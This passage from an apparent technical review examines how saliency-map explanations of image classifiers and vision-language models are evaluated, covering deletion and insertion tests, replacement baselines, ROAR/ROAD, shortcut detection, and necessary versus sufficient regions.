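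The usual reply is that an explanation of a model should describe the model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that are responsible for the right answer in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. They judge explanations by the second, even where the model relies on spurious cues. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) supports this choice by noting that a model may never have learned what its makers put in the data. For example, scoring a map of the network in *AttributionLab* against all the designed features would penalize the map for correctly leaving out the central ones.

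The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but object that this doesn't reveal why the model uses them. If a map marks the panel, a reader can correctly predict that covering the panel will affect the output. The map misleads only a reader who takes it to mean that the panel shows whether the lamp is lit. The reply therefore seems sufficient to defend a deletion test as a measure of effects on the output. But neither the reply nor a better deletion score helps someone who wants to know whether a VLM uses the right evidence.

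The association property has its own serious problem, which Martin and Haufe (2026) acknowledge in *cc-Shapley*. Suppose the question is whether two arrows in a picture point the same way, and each is equally likely to point left or right. The two arrows together determine the answer, but knowing the direction of only one doesn't help predict it. A method that strictly obeyed the property would therefore leave both arrows unmarked, whereas a deletion test could count both as important. If regions were judged one at a time, the arrows would also fall into the suppressor cell of the table, even though they are not a disturbance.

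To separate the two situations, Martin and Haufe argue, one has to know how the data came about. In their example a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, and the reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes in someone who ate nothing. After 100 grams of carbohydrate, breakfast explains it completely. A standard attribution method therefore finds that a large breakfast counts against diabetes, which is sensible as a correction to the reading and absurd as medicine. Their method calculates what breakfast would reveal about diabetes if someone had set the glucose level by intervention instead of observing it, and breakfast then gets no credit. But it requires a diagram of what causes what, and researchers rarely have one for a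 collection of photographs.

A simpler remedy is to score each region by its covariance with the model's output. In the lamp example, this gives 1 for the lamp and 0 for the panel. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends this approach to more complex models and treats credit for suppressors as a false positive. But simple covariance also gives 0 to both arrows, so it removes some genuine evidence along with the suppressors.

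### What to assume about the missing part

A related dispute concerns what to assume about a missing region. It arose over Shapley values, which divide an output among the parts of an input. To compute them, one starts with every part missing, restores the parts one at a time, and records how much each changes the expected output. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

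Independent filling takes values for the missing part from any other example, while conditional filling takes them only from examples that match the visible parts. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that uses only the first of two inputs that are always equal. In an equivalent X-ray example, half of the images show both a drain and a collapsed lung, and the other half show neither. The model outputs 1 if it finds a drain and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.5. For an X-ray with both, the output is 0.5 above that average, and this difference is what has to be divided between the drain and the lung.

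| Filling | Credit to the drain | Credit to the lung |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model ignores the lung, so restoring it with independent filling never changes the output. With conditional filling, restoring the lung first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because every X-ray with a collapsed lung also has a drain. Restoring it after the drain adds nothing, so its average contribution is 0.25. A doctor looking at the conditional map would see the lung marked as strongly as the drain.

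Janzing and colleagues conclude that independent filling is right. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output regardless of the causal relations outside the computer, so their effects can be studied by setting them directly. The main objection is that independent filling produces combinations that never occur, such as a drain beside a healthy lung. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still presents this as an open disagreement. Aas, Jullum and Løland defend conditional filling in risk management because the alternative evaluates the model where there are no data. Unusual combinations are useful for detecting shortcuts, though, as with the picture of a Ferrari that was given a source tag from a horse picture.

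Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice of filling method depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict death within five years from four facts about each of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional filling still gave body mass index some credit, because it correlates with waist size and the other facts the model used. That credit misrepresents the model's inputs, but it could alert an auditor to a model that has reconstructed a forbidden attribute from permitted ones.

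Chen and colleagues then compared the two rules on two tasks. For loan applications, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with independent filling. For cancer research, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. Conditional filling found more of the true genes because it spread credit to relevant genes the model did not use. The loan comparison is close to a deletion test, so it was likely to favour independent filling, which credits only features the model uses. Crediting only those features suits an applicant who wants a different decision from this bank's model. They recommend being true to the model for most explanations of AI systems, and true to the data when the model is only a tool for studying nature.

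Neither filling rule removes the credit that suppressors get. In the last row of the lamp table, the difference is 1, while the average is 2. Independent filling attributes the whole shortfall to the panel and none to the lamp, whose brightness happens to be average. Conditional filling splits the shortfall equally between them.

Painting every removed patch black in a deletion test is independent filling, because the replacement doesn't depend on the rest of the picture. Generating replacements that fit their surroundings is closer to conditional filling. A good score with black patches is therefore evidence about which regions the model uses, but offers little evidence about which regions contain relevant information.

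### Looking for shortcuts nobody knows about

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag by looking at heatmaps, which suggests that maps are a good way to discover shortcuts. Clark and colleagues tested this with 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. In one version of the training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each did, and in a third, none did. Models trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Given a random dog and a random cat, they ranked the dog as more dog-like 92% of the time when the test pictures had the same pattern of watermarks, but 79% of the time when watermarks were equally common on both animals.

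Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in every model, including models that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained over 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue to the animal explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used one of these methods with the same settings, so the heatmap on the horse tag was weaker evidence than it seemed. Cutting and pasting the tag, not the heatmap, established the shortcut. This is a good argument for checking maps by deletion, at least when someone already has a particular region in mind.

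In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature when nobody knows to look for it. They trained some image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and trained others to ignore these features. The maps usually showed a visible tag when the model relied on it, but they often showed it when the model ignored it too. On dog photographs, they compared plain gradient maps with an ideal map marking only the tag. The similarity score was 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that did not. None of the mapping methods reliably revealed a reliance on blur.

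They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew about the possible shortcuts and others did not. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
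|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Saliency maps made people more cautious about the faulty model, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and adding a warning didn't lower the rating further. People tended to reject the faulty model only when they had both a warning and scores for named concepts, which measure how much the output depends on a feature the user specifies.

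*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, from later in 2022, is more optimistic. It proposes comparing explanations from models with and without a shortcut, and reports that some kinds of explanation may reveal an unknown shortcut. But somebody checking a single finished model usually has no copy without the shortcut to compare it with.

Comparing many maps from one model can also reveal shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through their neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes in the collection and missed a second shortcut, which a program found by grouping similar heatmaps. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue strips added at the borders to make the pictures square. Changing how the strips were filled strongly affected its output. The program needed no information about aeroplanes to pick out the unusual group, but a person still had to recognise that the strips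 were not part of the aeroplanes.

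## What takes the place of a deleted pixel

Every pixel in a digital image must have some value, so deleting a patch means replacing it with another patch, which the model processes like any other part of the picture. Suppose a researcher deletes the tallest bar of the taxi histogram. Painting it white leaves an ordinary chart with one bar missing, and a good model would report the second-tallest bar. If the researcher paints the whole patch black instead, it could look like an even taller bar.

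The score of the original answer can therefore fall for several reasons. The model may have lost information it was using, which is what researchers want the test to detect. But the new patch may also have added misleading information, or made the picture so unlike the training images (out-of-distribution) that the model's response is close to arbitrary.

### A model with more than one correct ranking

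Strange pictures are only part of the problem. The replacement also matters for a model so simple that no input can confuse it, such as a linear model of two pixels:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2$$

For a picture with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, the score is 1.6. Replacing pixel $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight. Suppose $x_1$ averages 0.9 and $x_2$ averages 0 over the training images.

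| Replacement | Loss from replacing $x_1$ | Loss from replacing $x_2$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.0 | 0.6 | $x_1$ |
| Each pixel's average | 0.1 | 0.6 | $x_2$ |
| Random value from 0 to 1 (mean loss) | 0.5 | −0.9 | $x_1$ |

Every row is correct for the same model. Replacing a pixel with zero measures how much it adds compared with darkness, while replacing it with its average measures how much its departure from its usual value adds. Because $x_1$ is nearly always bright, its brightness here adds little by the second measure. With zeros, a map that ranks $x_1$ first has a deletion area of 0.7, against 0.9 for a map that ranks $x_2$ first (lower is better). With averages, the areas are 1.375 and 1.125, so the map that ranks $x_2$ first scores better.

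Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, for any linear model, when deleted pixels are set to zero, the maps with the smallest area under the deletion curve are those that rank pixels by weight times value. Several well-known methods, including RISE, produce that same ranking in linear models.

They also state that plain gradient maps, which rank pixels by weight alone, are best when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. This has the sign backwards. Such noise averages +0.5, so on average it raises the score by half the pixel's weight, which is 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$. Starting with the largest weight therefore raises the score fastest, which is the worst result on a deletion test. The reverse order, which starts with the smallest or most negative weights, gives the lowest area. Their broader point still holds, because the best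 order depends on the replacement. Their experiments also replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them, as in the last row of the table.

### Eleven replacements compared

Deep networks have no such simple formula, so Picard and colleagues measured the effect. They applied more than 15 mapping methods to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and scored a total of 14,000 explanations with 11 replacements, including single colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The methods' deletion ranking changed so much between replacements that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the replacement that suited it. The rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer, which they tested with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations.

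Insertion rankings were much steadier on ResNet-50, but this is only partly reassuring because about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. About 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Insertion starts from an image in which every pixel has been replaced, so it favors maps that bring the model back to familiar input in the fewest steps. This may be why the rankings agree. In the linear case, insertion depends on the replacement just as much as deletion does. Earlier work had found it promising to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, but this also gave unstable rankings when Picard and colleagues tried it with 10 replacements and 12 methods.

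They argue that a good replacement should remove information while keeping the image familiar to the model. They measured removal by how far the class scores fell, and familiarity by how close the image was to the nearest training image in the network's internal features. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures, and the ones that removed more information also produced less familiar images. The classifier also confidently assigned a class to most images that contained only the replacement, so the replacements were not neutral by themselves.

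Their own solution is to make a separate replacement for each model by searching for an image that sets all the features entering the model's last layer to zero, while keeping the frequency content typical of photographs. This gave a better trade-off than the existing replacements. The images for nine models looked very different from one another, so an image that works as a blank for one model apparently may not work for another.

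The method has several limits. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the network computes its class scores from the same features that the search sets to zero. A piece of a blank image may also not be blank once it is pasted into a photograph. Most importantly, Picard and colleagues don't report whether the new replacement makes the rankings of maps steadier, which was the problem they started with. Extending the idea to VLMs would add another difficulty, because what counts as no information depends on the question. A picture with no information about "How far did customers travel?" could still be enough to answer "Is this a chart?"

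### Lost information or a strange picture

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) show in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out parts of a picture can badly mislead a classifier. When they blacked out squares in a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares they chose. It seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Across 10,000 photographs, its labels were mostly unrelated to the picture once a quarter of it was black.

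They then ran a form of deletion test on four sets of perturbation-based maps, which came from the tested ResNet-50, an identical network trained separately, a vision transformer, and random numbers. All four sets changed the ResNet's answers at about the same rate. The test could not separate real explanations from random ones because almost any black squares changed the answer. The comparison with random order that Samek and colleagues introduced does at least expose this failure.

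In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of showing a network unfamiliar images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network could not use it.

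Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a given trained model, there is no doubt about what caused the fall, because the researcher replaced the pixels and the output changed. A model that had seen such pictures in training might respond differently, but it would be a different model, so its response does not show that the original network's fall was an artefact.

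Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and will misread one that depends on chance. They imagine a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a special "mask" symbol and compares the scores. The model never saw that symbol while training on the task, so its score for the symbol depends largely on chance factors such as its random initial weights. The importance assigned to every word then depends on those factors too.

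A deletion test with black patches does measure a causal effect on the model's output, as its defenders say. The problem seems to be that this effect depends partly on how the model responds to the black patches themselves. Two copies of a VLM that learned to read charts in the same way could respond differently to the patches, which would give them different deletion curves for the same saliency map.

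### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned their experiment into a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels in all of them, trained new networks on the result, and measured accuracy. If the maps are good, accuracy should fall quickly even after retraining. Three common methods, including plain gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two variants that combine maps from many noisy copies of each image did far better.

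Retraining on the altered images means they no longer differ from what the network was trained on, but the retrained network is not the one the map describes. Suppose a model diagnoses a collapsed lung only from the chest drain, and the map correctly marks the drain. If the drains are removed from every X-ray, a new model can learn to use the edge of the lung instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is a different one and that redundant information can keep accuracy from falling when informative pixels are removed. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason, arguing that it measures which pixels are informative in the data rather than which ones a particular model uses.

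An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues present in favour of retraining illustrates the difference. They generate 16 inputs as

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

where the answer is whether $z$ is positive, $\eta$ is a disturbance that all the inputs share, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is noise. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ differ from zero, so only four inputs contain any signal. When they removed the other 12 first, the accuracy of the original linear model soon fell. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 had gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking.

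But the 12 inputs are suppressors, like the panel beside the warning lamp. A least-squares model gives them weight because they help it subtract the disturbance $\eta$, so the test without retraining correctly showed that this model depends on them. A new model can cancel $\eta$ using the four informative inputs alone, which makes the 12 look useless after retraining. Both results are correct, but only the one without retraining describes the original model.

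Retraining also opens a new loophole, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) discovered in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object and the test paints over it, but a retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the paint. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. A network that saw which pixels a map had selected, but not their colors, named the class with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% when given the full pictures.

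They express the problem in terms of shared information $I$ between the class $C$, the shape of the removed area $M$, and the picture after replacement $x'$:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The test should measure only the first term on the right, the information left in the remaining pixels. If the replaced pixels are easy to recognise, the last term is zero, and the result also includes everything the shape reveals about the class.

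Rong and colleagues therefore make the removed area harder to spot by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. They then compare how eight mapping methods rank under different versions of the test. The figures below are rank correlations.

| Versions compared | One fixed colour | Noisy average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
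| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking, so they recommend skipping this step, which cuts computing time by about 99%. Their test, ROAD, is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, uses it to check a new mapping method for this kind of leak.

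The higher correlations are good evidence that a fixed colour had been distorting the rankings. They don't show that the new rankings are right, because two tests with the same bias can also agree. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that ROAR scores depend partly on the structure of the data, regardless of how good the model or the map is. It recommends reporting how smooth each map is alongside its score, and urges the same caution with ROAD. Averaging the neighbours also works only if they don't reveal what was in the gap. If the deleted pixels are a few pixels of clear sky, for example, the average is almost identical to them, so the test removes almost no information.

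### Blur and generated content

Blur is a popular replacement because it avoids sharp edges. Researchers who use it assume that the model needs fine detail and that the remaining coarse shapes do not reveal the answer. Jain and colleagues could still roughly guess the subject of photographs they had blurred completely. Blurring reduced ResNet-50's bias but did not eliminate it.

The assumption is especially doubtful for charts. Moderate blur makes the "40" on the axis of the taxi histogram unreadable, but you can still see which bar is tallest. A deletion test with blur would therefore tend to favour maps that mark the labels over maps that mark the bars, even if the model needs both. Shen's normalised score has a related weakness, because it counts the blurred copy as zero even though that copy may still contain useful information.

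An image generator can fill the gap with realistic content instead. This comes close to the conditional filling described earlier, but the test works only if the generator doesn't put the deleted evidence back. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map marks the snow and the test deletes it, but the generator fills the gap with new snow based on the rest of the picture. The score stays high, so the correct map fails the test. Picard and colleagues also show two very different maps, one of them nearly random. The generator restores almost the same picture after either map's deletions, so both maps would get similar deletion scores.

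Replacing deleted pixels with realistic content may still leave the model with an unfamiliar image. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* that a picture can look plausible to people without belonging to the distribution that the model learned. Hase and colleagues found a similar problem with text. When they averaged a model's predictions over likely substitutes for the missing words, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best replacement. In one experiment on chest X-rays, covering regions with black boxes worked better than editing them realistically.

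Qiu and colleagues prefer to keep the altered images and give less weight to the strange ones. They multiply the model's score for each image by an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how normal the image is. This makes sense when building a map from thousands of altered copies, since it limits the influence of unreliable ones. But applying the same weights to a deletion curve would make the curve fall simply because the images were getting stranger.

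Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, avoid removing pixels. They add a faint copy of the map to the image and measure how much accuracy falls. The image stays close to the original, but the test measures sensitivity to tiny changes, which is also what a gradient measures. They expected plain gradient maps to be the most faithful, and these did perform best with the highest-scoring models. By this measure, $x_2$ in the linear example is three times as important as $x_1$ whatever their values, which is correct for a tiny equal change to each pixel but doesn't show the effect of removing one.

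### Leaving patches out

A vision transformer works on a list of patch vectors, so a researcher can remove a patch by leaving out its vector instead of replacing its pixels. The other vectors keep the codes that mark their positions, so the remaining patches don't shift to fill the gap.

Jain and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the bias. A small vision transformer kept its original answers even when large parts of the image were missing, and when its answer did change, the new one was usually related to the old. The deletion test also began to distinguish between maps. Deletions guided by the model's own maps changed the most answers, followed by those guided by the maps of an identical transformer trained separately. Deletions guided by random maps or the ResNet's maps changed few answers. Training a transformer with half of its patches missing made little difference to these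 results, so ordinary training seems to have been enough.

Painting patches black also did much less harm to the transformer than to the ResNet, though leaving them out did even less. Many of the most alarming results about black patches come from older networks, so they may overstate the problem for VLMs. That doesn't make deletion rankings reliable, because Picard and colleagues found unstable rankings with a vision transformer too, and the linear example shows that rankings can differ even when no input is unusual.

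*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that leaving out patches causes no such bias. This claim goes further than the evidence from Jain and colleagues, who tested small image classifiers. The method assumes that the model treats a shorter list of patches as a partly hidden picture rather than a different one. The missing positions still outline the deleted region.

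In a VLM, the result of a deletion test can depend on where the patches are removed. If the researcher removes them before the vision transformer, their content never enters the model. If the researcher instead removes visual tokens just before the language model, the remaining tokens may already carry information from the deleted patches. A small drop in the score could mean either that the region was unimportant or that its content had spread to other tokens.

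Keeping the position codes also seems important. In the text models that Hase and colleagues tested, hiding words from the attention heads worked better than cutting them out and closing the gap, by almost five points of accuracy in one comparison.

### Training on masked inputs

The most direct remedy is to train the model on masked inputs. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with random words removed, leaving 5% to 50% of them. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of what to put in place of the missing words almost stopped mattering.

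Training on masked text also reduced the effect of deletion. Hase and colleagues used random search to find the words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence. On one set of yes-or-no questions, removing them lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 in models trained on masked text. The researchers explain that it is easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme with unfamiliar inputs. A steep deletion curve may therefore partly reflect how easily gaps disrupt the model. Unlike ROAR, training on masked text allows researchers to test the same model that people will use, provided its developers trained it this way from the start.

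Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, build masking into an image classifier. One network produces a mask for each picture, and random noise with the picture's own average and spread fills the hidden areas. A second network learns to classify both the masked and the intact picture. The cost in accuracy was small on large photographs and greater on small ones:

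| Accuracy | Ordinary network | Trained on both, intact pictures | Trained on both, masked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 70.2% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 75.5% | 73.8% | 67.0% |

On 500 photographs, the masks did better on deletion, with an area of 16.0% against 18.7% for maps made by hiding one region at a time. The two were almost level on insertion, at 57.5% and 57.2%. But the region-hiding maps did better on deletion over roughly the first 20% of pixels, so the 15% cap that Gevaert and colleagues use would have reversed the deletion result.

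The training also suits the insertion test better than the deletion test. The classifier was trained on pictures in which noise hid the less important parts. An insertion test produces similar pictures, but a deletion test produces pictures with the more important parts hidden, which the classifier was not trained on.

Formby and colleagues say their masks show which features are sufficient for an answer, but caution that they don't fully explain the decision. Even the claim of sufficiency needs care, because the network that draws the mask takes the whole picture as input. It could learn to encode the class in the shape of the hidden area, much like the word selectors that Jacovi and Goldberg examined. The training penalises masks that are ragged or keep too much of the picture, which limits this encoding but doesn't rule it out. Hase and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the missing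 words at random during training.

Researchers who study a finished VLM usually can't retrain it, but they can repeat a deletion test with several replacements and give each one its own control. Deleting patches in random order is an imperfect control, because scattered patches create more edges than the compact regions that many maps mark. A closer control would delete a region of the same shape elsewhere in the picture. If the map beats that control with white patches, with blur and with patches left out, its success is unlikely to come from the strangeness of the altered images. If it beats the control with only one replacement, the result may be due to that replacement.

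## Necessary, sufficient and redundant regions

Even if deleted patches were replaced perfectly, a deletion test could give a correct map a bad score, because a picture can contain the same evidence twice.

A region is necessary for an answer if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model gives the answer when it sees that region alone. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both in terms of scores. Let $f(x)$ be the score for the whole picture, $f_S(x)$ the average score when only the region $S$ stays and replacements fill the rest, and $f_\emptyset(x)$ the average score when replacements fill everything. With a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the region is sufficient if

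$$|f(x) - f_S(x)| \le \epsilon$$

and necessary if

$$|f_{S^c}(x) - f_\emptyset(x)| \le \epsilon$$

where $S^c$ is the rest of the picture. Without a necessary region, then, the rest of the picture supports the answer no better than an empty picture would. A curve that falls early in a deletion test is evidence that the top-ranked regions are necessary, and one that rises early in an insertion test is evidence that they are sufficient.

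The two kinds of region can look very different. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, searched for the smallest region of each kind in a photograph of seals. The classifier was over 90% confident of "seal" when given only a small area that included part of one seal's face and whiskers. To stop it from classifying the image as "seal", they had to remove a much larger area containing all the evidence of seals.

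### Two dogs

A photograph shows one dog on the left and another on the right. Someone asks a VLM "Is there a dog?" and then "Is there more than one dog?" The right answer to both questions is yes. An idealised model gives "yes" these scores:

| Visible | Is there a dog? | Is there more than one dog? |
|---|---|---|
| Both dogs | 1 | 1 |
| Left dog only | 1 | 0 |
| Right dog only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

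If an image shows two dogs, deleting one doesn't change the answer to "Is there a dog?", because either dog is enough for a yes. Deleting either one does change the answer to "Is there more than one dog?", because a yes requires both. Someone who deleted one dog at a time would conclude that neither dog mattered for the first question and that each was responsible for the whole answer to the second.

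Shapley values avoid both extremes by averaging over the orders in which the dogs could be restored. For "Is there a dog?", the dog restored first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. For "Is there more than one dog?", the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each again gets 0.5. The values now add up to the full score in both cases, but they no longer show that the model needs one dog for one question and two for the other. An interaction term does show this:

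$$\Delta = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{left}) - v(\text{right}) + v(\text{neither})$$

| | Is there a dog? | Is there more than one dog? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from deleting one dog | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from showing one dog alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each dog | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

A negative interaction between two regions means that they duplicate each other, and a positive one means that they work only together. A saliency map cannot show these interactions because it scores each region separately.

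*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* recommends looking for a small region that is both sufficient and necessary, by minimising a weighted sum of the two error terms from its definitions. This finds more of the evidence than searching for a sufficient region or a necessary region alone. In this photograph, however, that region is the two dogs together for both questions. A map that marks both dogs is right each time, but it doesn't show which kind of question the model was answering.

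The effect on deletion and insertion scores is easy to calculate if the photograph has four patches, two with a dog and two with grass. The areas below follow the same rule as in the taxi histogram, so a lower area is better for deletion and a higher area is better for insertion.

| Order in the map | Is there a dog? Deletion | Is there a dog? Insertion | More than one? Deletion | More than one? Insertion |
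|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, dog, grass, grass | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Dog, grass, grass, dog | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Grass, grass, dog, dog | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

When either dog is enough, a map that highlights only one dog gets the best possible insertion score, but its deletion score is the same as that of a map that ranks the grass first. When the model needs both dogs, the one-dog map gets the best possible deletion score and the same insertion score as the grass map. The best possible deletion score is 0.375 when either dog is enough and 0.125 when both are needed, so an average over many questions depends on the amount of duplication in the pictures as well as the quality of the maps.

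### Pictures with several sufficient regions

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) conclude that a low deletion score depends on the model and the picture rather than on the quality of the explanation. Their tool, ReX, covers combinations of regions to rank the pixels, then adds pixels in that order until the classifier gives its original answer. The resulting regions averaged 3 to 5% of the picture. For one photograph of a starfish, the ranking had four separate peaks, each leading to a region that was enough for the classifier to answer "starfish". The ranking had an excellent insertion score of 0.97 but a deletion score of 0.32, compared with 0.1 for a photograph of a bison with one important area. Insertion and deletion scores are both relative to the classifier's confidence when it is given the whole picture.

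Some of Chockler and colleagues' results fit this well. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, GradientSHAP had the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.098, but an insertion score of only 0.647. ReX scored 0.340 on deletion and 1.110 on insertion. (Insertion can exceed 1 because the classifier is sometimes more confident without the distracting parts of a picture.) The researchers suggest that a map does well on deletion if it ranks the pixels after the first sufficient region almost at random, because deleting them in that order breaks up all the remaining regions at once.

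That explanation is plausible, but they have an interest in it because their own tool does poorly on deletion. Gradient maps also tend to have scattered high scores, and the scattered holes left by deletion can disturb a classifier whether or not the picture contains duplicate evidence. The starfish and bison examples can't separate these explanations, but comparing many pictures that have one sufficient region with many that have several would help.

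The conflict between the two tests doesn't depend on damaged pictures, though. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, give the example of a cat that a classifier could recognise from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Suppose the classifier needs at least one complete pair. The quickest way to make it recognise the cat is to insert a pair, such as the ears and nose. The quickest way to stop it is to delete one part of each pair, such as the nose, the tail and the fur, which takes three deletions. No ranking of the six parts is best on both tests, because one that starts with a complete pair leaves the other two pairs intact after two deletions and so needs at least four to remove the answer.

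This is an instance of a general rule that *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* credits to Ignatiev and others. Every minimal necessary region overlaps every minimal sufficient region, assuming that a sufficient region stays sufficient when more of the picture is shown. If the two didn't overlap, deleting the necessary region would leave the sufficient one intact, and the answer wouldn't change. So maps that do well on deletion and maps that do well on insertion should overlap, but they needn't mark the same things.

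### Whether one of two dogs is a cause

Petsiuk and colleagues base their case for calling deletion a causal metric on the but-for test used in law, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If a photo shows two dogs, neither dog passes this test as a cause of the "yes" to "Is there a dog?", because the other would still be there. That seems wrong, since the model got its answer from the dogs.

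Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused one particular event, to deal with such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example of a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, when either would have been enough. The original definition lets us suppose that nobody dropped the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. The definition applies to the photograph in the same way. If we suppose the right-hand dog is absent, the answer depends on the left-hand dog, and vice versa, so each dog is a cause.

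One objection to the original definition is that it counts some things that did nothing as causes. In one example Halpern discusses, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the person who drinks it survives. The antidote would have saved the drinker if the coffee had been poisoned, so the original definition counts it as a cause of survival, though most people would disagree. Similarly, a region of a picture could count as a cause only because it would matter in some edited picture that the model never saw.

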